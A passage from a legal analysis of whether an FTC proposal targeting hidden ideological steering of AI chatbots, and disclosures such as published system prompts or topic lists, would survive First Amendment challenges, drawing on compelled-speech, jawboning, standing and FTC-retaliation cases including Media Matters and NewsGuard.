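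The Court applied the test again in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010). Congress had required law firms that help people file for bankruptcy to call themselves debt relief agencies in their advertisements, and a Minnesota firm complained that the term would confuse the public. The Court upheld the rule. *Milavetz* helps the FTC because it shows that the government can sometimes make a business use a label it dislikes. But people can check whether a law firm handles bankruptcies, and they have no comparable way to check whether a chatbot puts ideology above accuracy.

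*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned clinics in California that counselled pregnant women against abortion. The state made licensed clinics post a notice with a telephone number, saying that public programmes offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held, five to four, that the notice probably violated the First Amendment. It said *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial topic.

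The objectors rely mostly on that half of the decision, but the other half may be just as bad for the FTC. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose a fact about themselves, that they were unlicensed. The Court ruled against that notice too, because the state had shown only a hypothetical risk that women were being misled and the notice was a heavy burden. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to include a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. The FTC has not yet identified a chatbot that a developer secretly steered toward a political goal, and it wants disclosures to be more prominent the more they surprise people. A court could therefore reject even a factual notice for lack of evidence.

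*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015) involved the disclosure closest to a forced confession. Congress wanted to discourage companies from buying minerals that financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under the resulting rule, some companies had to state on their websites that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'" The federal appeals court in Washington held that this requirement violated the First Amendment. It thought the phrase made companies accept moral blame for a war, and that letting them add their own explanation did not fix this. But the court left in place the duty to investigate and report where the minerals came from.

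Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote the court's complaint about making a company "publicly condemn itself." The comparison is a good one because either agency could define its terms carefully and say the label was literally true, but customers would still understand it as an admission of wrongdoing. The FTC does have one advantage, since the appeals court thought *Zauderer* covered only advertising and labels, and the FTC would be correcting an impression that it says advertising created.

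A California law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, challenged the law, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court held that the reporting requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies explain their opinions on divisive subjects, which is not commercial speech. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions. The ACLU concludes from the case that the government may not make platforms "convey the company's policy views on intensely debated and politically fraught topics."

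The judges in *X Corp.* left room for some transparency requirements. They suggested that California might have been able to ask whether a company moderated certain categories of speech without making the company define those categories. Their ruling covered the required reports, not the separate duty to publish existing terms of service. Whether the government can require disclosures about a developer's instructions to its model may therefore depend on whether it asks for the instructions themselves or for the developer's opinion of them.

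### Disclosure law in 2026

A similar question has delayed *Volokh v. James*. In 2022, after a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, the state of New York passed a law requiring social media networks to give users a way to report "hateful conduct" and to publish a policy on how they would respond. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs a legal blog, and two online platforms sued.

In 2025 a federal appeals court said the First Amendment challenge to New York's hateful conduct law depended on what the law meant. In a passage the ACLU quotes, the court explained that if networks had to provide a mechanism specifically for reporting hateful conduct, as New York defined it, the law would make them promote the state's view of which speech people should report. The law would then have to pass intermediate or strict scrutiny. The court asked New York's highest court to interpret the law, and that court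 answered on June 23, 2026, leaving the First Amendment question to the federal judges. The appeals court's reasoning suggests that a disclosure requirement is safer if companies can use their own categories, and the FTC could allow this without waiting for the case to be decided.

Developers have also begun to challenge laws written for AI. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers publish summaries of the data they use to train generative models. It argued that the law forced it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. The compelled-speech claim is harder to make than X's was, because a developer can list its sources without giving an opinion about them.

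Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote a June 2026 *Lawfare* article by Bahrad Sokhansanj and Mackenzie Arnold that draws the same distinction. Sokhansanj and Arnold think laws on training data are easier to defend when they require facts, such as sources, than when they require judgments, such as an assessment of possible bias. They also warn that some courts seem to be reconsidering how to review corporate disclosure requirements in general, so even *Zauderer* may protect the government less than it once did.

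### Three possible labels

The FTC has not written the notice it has in mind, and the wording of the notice would probably decide the case. The developer with the slanted minimum-wage answers could publish its system prompt, list the topics on which it instructs the model, or tell users that the chatbot is "not designed to give the best answer possible."

A published system prompt should count as purely factual because the text already exists and the developer would not have to add an opinion about it. If the prompt tells the model to stress one side of the abortion debate, the subject is controversial, but what the prompt says is not in dispute. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a law requiring publication might survive a First Amendment challenge even if the prompt is protected speech.

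The developer's best argument would be about the burden on its speech, since a system prompt resembles an editor's memo to reporters. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), a retired army officer sued the makers of *60 Minutes* for libel, and the Supreme Court let him question a producer about editorial decisions. But it added that a law opening the editorial process to official inspection for some general public purpose would be unconstitutional. The Court was less strict in *Moody*, where the Florida and Texas laws also required platforms to explain to users why they removed posts. Citing *Zauderer*, it told the lower courts to ask whether those requirements unduly burdened expression. That makes it hard to accept Jindia and colleagues' claim that *Zauderer* is "wholly inapplicable" to content moderation policies.

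Publishing the system prompt would also leave much of the steering undisclosed. If the developer slanted its answers through the guidelines it gave to raters, the prompt might show no sign of it. Users may not learn much even from an instruction that appears in the prompt, because researchers disagree about how reliably such instructions control a model.

A list of topics could cover rater guidelines as well as the prompt. It might read, "We give this model specific instructions on immigration, abortion and the minimum wage." That is a factual statement about the product, and it resembles what the judges in *X Corp.* thought California could have required. It would probably satisfy *Zauderer* if the developer chose the topics. If the FTC required a list of "ideological" topics, the developer would have to say whether vaccine safety or climate change was one of them, which would again be an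 opinion.

The list does not reveal which way the developer leaned. A company that told its model to present both sides of the minimum-wage debate would publish the same words as one that told it to play down job losses. Some users might assume a slant where there was none. The FTC might also decide that the list had not changed users' expectations enough to prevent deception.

Of the possible disclosures, a notice that a chatbot is "not designed to give the best answer possible" is the most likely to satisfy the FTC, but it is also the one a court is least likely to uphold. The phrase comes from Szóka and colleagues, who adapted it from the agency's wording. They argue that whether an editorial choice makes an answer worse is a matter of opinion, and that developers make such choices because they expect them to improve answers. ZwillGen's point that accuracy has no default setting leads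 to the same conclusion.

Courts have rejected warnings that had much more scientific support. California wanted a cancer warning on glyphosate, a common weedkiller, because an international agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic. The US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the warning was not purely factual and uncontroversial, even in versions that mentioned the disagreement. Economists are at least as divided over minimum wages as regulators are over glyphosate.

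The FTC would have more freedom after proving deception against a particular company. The maker of Listerine had advertised for decades that the mouthwash helped with colds. In *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), a federal appeals court let the agency make the company say in future advertisements that Listerine did not. But the court removed the phrase "Contrary to prior advertising," which it thought might serve only to humiliate the company. Under that approach, the FTC could make the minimum-wage developer disclose what it had told its raters, but would have much more trouble making the developer add that the instruction had made the chatbot worse.

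### How prominent the notice would have to be

AI companies already warn users about errors. ICLE quotes OpenAI's statement that "[a]ccuracy will never reach 100%." Grok has a slogan about seeking truth, but ICLE notes that its terms tell users not to rely on its outputs as truth. Purnell and Thierer think such statements make it unlikely that the FTC could prove users were deceived, and they doubt that any further ideological disclosure could satisfy both the agency and the Constitution.

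These warnings are about honest mistakes, not deliberate slant. Most of the warnings that ICLE lists appear in terms of service, where the FTC says a disclosure would not be enough.

The agency gives companies a sliding scale of prominence but little other help in deciding what disclosure would be enough. Washington Legal Foundation calls this guidance "musing" and says the agency will apparently know a good disclaimer when it sees one. It predicts that companies will make their chatbots as bland as possible, even for users who want something provocative. The ACLU worries that such an open-ended standard would let the FTC police editorial decisions by repeatedly finding companies' disclosures inadequate.

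The FTC has a partial defence against the charge of vagueness, since its standard follows earlier deception cases, as Sayyed accepts. A rule that fixed the size and wording of every notice would be more predictable but would look even more like compelled speech. However, vagueness does more harm here than in vitamin advertising, because a nervous company can protect itself by removing political content.

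The Washington Legal Foundation also expects companies to put the notice on everything. Sellers in California have done this with the cancer warnings that Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure, requires for listed chemicals. The warnings are now so common that most people ignore them. If every chatbot carried a notice about a possible hidden agenda, the foundation says, users would either stop noticing it or stop using chatbots, and driving users away would defeat the administration's aim of promoting AI.

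This argument is somewhat at odds with the complaint about forced confessions, since a company would be unlikely to volunteer for a humiliating label it did not need. Both could still be right at different times. The first developer to publish the notice might lose customers to its competitors, but once every developer had published it, the notice would embarrass none of them and would no longer help users tell a slanted chatbot from a neutral one.

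### What the objectors would accept

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF offer the most developed alternatives. They suggest model cards, short documents that list specified technical facts about a model, much as a nutrition label does for food. Many developers already publish them. A study of 32,000 cards found that most of the widely downloaded models had one, though some cards were much more informative than others. The groups think a carefully drafted law could require model cards. A standard card would let a buyer compare training sources or test results, but it would reveal hidden steering only if it included a line for the developer's instructions.

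The three groups also favour publishing system prompts, which is already one way for vendors to comply with the 2025 order on government purchases. They cite a 2026 study by Anna Neumann and colleagues in which 89 percent of participants supported some level of system prompt transparency. The groups do not report how many people took part or how the researchers worded the question. "Some level" could also mean anything from a short summary to the full text, so the figure is better evidence that people like the idea than that they would support a law requiring companies to publish full prompts.

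Their third suggestion is to use benchmark results (scores on standard tests) to support claims that a company has already chosen to make. One proposal they cite would turn model cards into structured lists of claims, each linked to its evidence, so that others could later check whether the evidence still held. This suggestion raises the fewest constitutional problems of the three because it requires no new statement from the company. It would not affect a developer that makes no measurable claims.

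None of the objectors argues against model cards by name, but some of their theories would rule out a legal duty to publish one. If *Zauderer* never covers what Jindia and colleagues call "systemic disclosures," a mandatory card describing how a developer shapes its model's answers would be hard to defend in court. Jindia and colleagues do, however, want more transparency and audits. Purnell and Thierer would rely on independent tests of political bias, which they compare to professional reviews of video games. The Cato Institute prefers public education, and Szóka and colleagues think users can compare rival chatbots. These approaches avoid compelled speech, but reviewers and users can judge only the answers, not what the developer told its raters.

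Sayyed's safe harbour, for companies that describe their objectives factually and in their own words, would make those instructions public without a general mandate. The developer could write, "We train this model to give more weight to studies that find few job losses from minimum-wage increases." Users would learn more from that sentence than from an admission that the chatbot has an ideology, and the FTC could check it against the rater guidelines without consulting an economist.

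The Washington Legal Foundation might still object that the company was speaking under threat. But the threat would be much easier to defend if the FTC brought cases only against companies that had made a specific promise, as Sayyed also recommends. The safe harbour would work only if the agency accepted the developer's sentence as sufficient, even without an admission that the developer put anything ahead of accuracy.

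## Whether a non-binding statement can restrain speech, and who could challenge it

The FTC can answer many of the objections by pointing out that a policy statement is not legally binding. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that officials can suppress speech without ordering anyone to stop. They rely on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a Supreme Court case about paperback books.

### Threats without orders

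In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its members listed books and magazines they considered unsuitable for people under 18 and sent the lists to distributors on official stationery. The commission thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. It also gave its lists to local police.

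One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. A police officer usually visited soon after each one to ask what the firm had done about it. The firm stopped filling orders for the listed books, which included *Peyton Place*, and returned unsold copies to the publishers.

Four publishers sued, and Rhode Island answered that the commission only gave advice and could not punish anyone. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, 8-1. Justice Brennan wrote that people do not "lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them. Silverstein had taken the books off the market before any court decided whether they were obscene.

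The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that supervises banks and insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would be lenient about other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups, especially the National Rifle Association (NRA). She then published guidance letters urging banks and insurers to consider how dealing with the NRA might harm their reputations. Lloyd's and two other companies later settled with her department, paid millions of dollars in fines and gave up NRA-endorsed insurance programmes.

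The Court held unanimously that the NRA's allegations, if true, stated a First Amendment claim. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish the group's advocacy, even though some of the insurance was illegal. By the same reasoning, the FTC could violate the First Amendment by threatening an AI company to suppress its views, even if the company had misled its customers.

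Despite the NRA's victory, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Prior restraint or coercion

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call the proposal a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The term usually means an order or licensing system, such as an injunction against a newspaper or a rule requiring a censor's approval before a cinema shows a film. The FTC has proposed neither. A developer could release a chatbot without asking the agency, which would have to prove deception after the fact.

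The three groups have some support for the label, because the Court described Rhode Island's scheme as a system of "prior administrative restraints." But the Rhode Island commission had named particular books, so Silverstein knew which ones to take off the shelves, whereas the FTC has not told any company which answers to remove.

The objectors' concern is better described as coercion. In *Vullo* the Court discussed factors that help distinguish a threat from persuasion: the official's wording and tone, her authority over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. The FTC clearly has authority over AI companies, and it says hidden steering probably breaks the law. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* described the proposal as a warning that companies risked federal enforcement.

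Ferguson's remarks could also matter. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has sued the FTC over an investigation. Its complaint (NewsGuard, 2026) quotes him speaking in April 2025 of the agency's "tremendous array of investigative tools" and its "coercive power." NewsGuard says he meant to make online publishers obey.

Even so, the proposal alone is probably too general to count as coercion. Agencies routinely tell an industry how they read the law, and courts would be reluctant to treat every such document as a threat. A letter to one developer about its chatbot's answers on race or immigration would be much closer to *Bantam Books*, especially if the FTC cited the policy statement and asked what the developer planned to do. The warning to Apple News about its choice of stories shows the agency is willing to write such letters.

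### Why a company might give in

In footnote 37, the FTC concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw." Sayyed objects that a policy statement is meant to give companies certainty, so the FTC should not base liability on "a line its drafters acknowledge they cannot draw." He says the vagueness also raises a fair notice problem, since the Constitution requires that people be able to tell what the law forbids.

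A developer's lawyer has to advise the company before anyone knows which outputs the FTC would treat as unlawful, but she can be fairly sure that an investigation would be expensive. The FTC can send a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, without first getting a judge's approval. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and took part in at least ten working sessions with FTC staff, who still wanted more, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

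Deleting a paragraph from its guidelines for raters would cost a company almost nothing compared with defending it in court. The company might delete it even if its lawyer expected to win, and users would lose answers that the FTC had no right to penalise.

The threat has limits, though. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It relies mainly on orders, which typically last 20 years and under which each later violation can cost more than $50,000. That is serious, but less severe than the criminal prosecution Silverstein's firm faced. The largest AI companies can also afford to sue the government, as Anthropic did over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk, but a small developer is more likely to give in.

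Some deterrence is also the purpose of consumer protection law. If a company that slants its answers stops advertising them as neutral, the FTC has achieved something useful. The First Amendment problem arises when companies that have deceived nobody change their answers.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF name no AI company that changed a model or its marketing because of the proposal, although they were writing only a month after it came out. They cite Meta as an example, saying that an earlier FTC inquiry into censorship by social media companies "seemed to work" because Meta later loosened its rules on abusive language about LGBTQ+ people. But Meta announced its main overhaul on January 7, 2025, before the FTC opened the inquiry on February 20, so it was not responding to that inquiry, though it may have been trying to please the incoming administration.

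Outsiders would also have trouble knowing whether a developer had changed its models because of the proposal. A developer can rewrite its system prompt or rater guidelines without telling anyone, and may have other reasons to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, after the order on government purchases and months before the FTC's proposal. If their models became more even-handed in late 2026, that would not show that the FTC caused the change.

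### Suing over the statement

A company that wanted to challenge the policy statement directly would have to sue before the FTC had accused it of anything. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts generally review only final agency action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court said an action is final when the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. A draft fails the first condition. An adopted statement would meet it but probably fail the second, because companies would have the same legal duties as before.

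The Supreme Court has applied the final-action requirement strictly in suits against the FTC. In *FTC v. Standard Oil of California* (1980), an oil company said that political pressure over gasoline shortages had led the agency to file a complaint against it without enough evidence. The Court held that even a formal complaint was not final action, and that the expense of defending against it did not entitle the company to immediate review. A challenge to a policy statement that accuses nobody is even less likely to succeed.

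A developer could instead bring a First Amendment claim and argue that it faces a credible threat of enforcement. The most helpful precedent is *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). Ohio had made some false statements about political candidates a crime. An anti-abortion group wanted to accuse a congressman of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, and a panel of the state elections commission found probable cause that this broke the law. The congressman lost his election and withdrew his complaint, but the Supreme Court unanimously let the group challenge the law because the group planned to make similar statements in the future. An appeals court struck the law down in 2016.

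The Ohio commission in *Driehaus* was judging political truth, which is what the objectors fear the FTC will do. But the anti-abortion group in that case was challenging a criminal statute that officials had already applied to it, while a developer would be challenging a reading of Section 5 that the FTC has not yet enforced against anyone. The developer would not have to admit deceiving customers, since the Court did not make the group admit that it planned to lie. It would still have to describe design choices that the FTC might plausibly call hidden steering, and few companies would want to disclose those in a lawsuit.

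A judge might also find the dispute unripe, meaning too undeveloped to decide. Much depends on what a company promised and how it trained its model, so a court would have little to examine until the FTC chose a case.

Users and advocacy groups would have a harder time challenging the statement. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), five social media users and two states said federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Court ruled that they could not sue because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them in the future. A chatbot user would have the same difficulty proving that an answer had changed because of the FTC.

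Congress may make such suits easier. In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, it would allow lawsuits against federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, changing or removing generated speech. The bill's findings say that such providers "have a right to independent editorial judgment," though the Supreme Court has left that question open.

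### Waiting for the FTC to act

A company that the FTC accuses of deception can raise every First Amendment argument in its defence. It does not need to prove standing or finality, and the court would have actual advertisements and training guidelines to consider. Judges would also owe the policy statement little deference, because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) requires courts to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means.

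The drawback is that the company must first go through the investigation and the case. If the FTC uses its own administrative process, the commissioners who approved the complaint also decide the internal appeal, and only then can the company go to a federal appeals court. Most companies settle. DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Workado all accepted orders, so no court tested the FTC's claims against them. If the first developer accused of hidden steering also settled, the agency could cite the settlement as an example to others, and the constitutional question would remain open.

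### The Media Matters case

A company can sometimes sue earlier if it can show that the FTC is investigating it in retaliation for its speech. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, did this successfully. In November 2023, it reported that major companies' advertisements had appeared next to antisemitic posts on X. Elon Musk, who owns X, threatened a "thermonuclear" lawsuit and then sued. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records, but federal courts blocked both demands as probable retaliation.

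On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent Media Matters a demand of its own, which ran to 16 pages and covered 20 categories of material, including the group's methods for evaluating news sources. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit noted that the agency had left out the explanation of the suspected violation that the statute requires.

The recipient of such a demand normally has to wait to challenge it until the FTC asks a court to enforce it. Media Matters sued in June 2025 without waiting, and Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand on August 15. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation calls blocking a demand before enforcement "almost unheard of." On October 23, the appeals court refused, 2-1, to suspend her ruling while the FTC appealed.

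The majority relied on evidence that the demand was already affecting Media Matters. Other organisations had stopped communicating with the group, and its editors had decided not to report on speech restrictions in an advertising merger that the FTC had approved. The judges reasoned that if Media Matters had to wait, the FTC could leave the demand pending and prevent any court from reviewing the harm.

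To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the government's action. At that stage the FTC disputed only causation, and Media Matters had unusually good evidence of it. Before becoming chairman, Ferguson had called for investigations of advertiser boycotts and complained about progressives "fighting disinformation." A senior staff member he later hired had called Media Matters "scum of the earth." The judges still stressed that the facts were "unique" and that the group faced "daunting legal hurdles" before it could win the whole case.

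The appeals court never ruled on the appeal itself. It heard argument on April 13, 2026, and according to Media Matters (2026), Judge Patricia Millett asked the FTC's lawyer whether there was anything "radically left" about being anti-Nazi. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* shows that the FTC filed notice a week later that it had withdrawn the demand. According to MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters*, the agency said that settlements with the advertising companies Dentsu, Publicis and WPP had "resolved the issues." Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid a loss.

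The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the appeal on May 4. The same day, Media Matters dropped its lawsuit and announced that the FTC had agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand. The last ruling on the substance of the dispute is therefore the preliminary order of October 2025. Other targets can cite it, but it carries less weight than a full decision would have.

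### Whether an AI company could do the same

NewsGuard's case shows how important evidence of harm is to a challenge. It received an FTC demand on the same day as Media Matters and made a similar claim. The FTC denied that it had retaliated or acted because of NewsGuard's speech. Judge Dabney Friedrich doubted that the demand was an enforcement action NewsGuard could challenge, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC drops demand for documents from NewsGuard* (2026) reports that she denied an injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm.

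The FTC withdrew that demand too, on April 16, but NewsGuard still faced the FTC's settlements with large advertising agencies, which barred them from directing clients' money based on views about the accuracy of news reporting unless a client asked them to. The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* argues that the FTC had merely switched to indirect pressure. NewsGuard kept litigating, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeals judges also questioned its lawyer about what harm it had suffered.

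These settlements resemble the ones in *Vullo*, where a regulator obtained promises from companies and those promises hurt a speaker who was not part of the deal. The FTC could similarly settle with an AI developer that agreed to remove certain instructions from its model, and people who preferred the old answers would have had no say.

A more recent Supreme Court decision, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (April 29, 2026), may help AI companies sue early. New Jersey had subpoenaed an anti-abortion pregnancy centre for information about its donors. The Court held unanimously that the subpoena itself injured the centre by discouraging donors from associating with it, even though no court had enforced the subpoena (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). Media Matters quickly said the decision supported its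 own right to sue (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

A developer has customers instead of donors, so it could not rely on *First Choice* as easily. It would need evidence that the FTC's demand was already changing its speech, such as an email telling staff to stop work on answers about racial discrimination. It would also have to prove the FTC's motive, and the FTC could say it was investigating advertisements for a commercial product, a more ordinary subject for the agency than a nonprofit's journalism.

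Hostile statements by the president might help such a company. In November 2026 a federal judge halted the Federal Communications Commission's early review of ABC's broadcast licences. Common Dreams' *Free Speech Advocates Say Ruling Against FCC Carries Lesson for Media Outlets* (2026) reports that the judge found evidence that the commission's chairman had acted at Trump's behest.

Blocking an FTC investigation does not necessarily prevent a lawsuit. In June 2026, the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit a month after a federal court found that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment, according to Techdirt's *FTC Sues Transgender Health Nonprofit* (2026).

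### After the comment period

*EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), published three days after the comment period closed, repeated EFF's request that the FTC withdraw the proposal. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have adopted, revised or withdrawn it, or to have brought a case on the theory of hidden ideological steering.

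The FTC does not appear to have answered the First Amendment comments, and it has no legal duty to answer comments on a policy statement. If it adopts the statement without replying, a court could not strike the statement down on that ground alone, but judges would have less cause to find the FTC's reasoning persuasive.

The FTC has meanwhile been investigating AI companies on other grounds. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed issuing subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

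The investigation uses the FTC's existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, which the agency also invokes in the proposal, but the reported subjects do not include political slant. If the agency accused a company of misdescribing its safeguards, it could rely on ordinary deception law, and a court could decide the case without considering whether a chatbot's political answers are biased.
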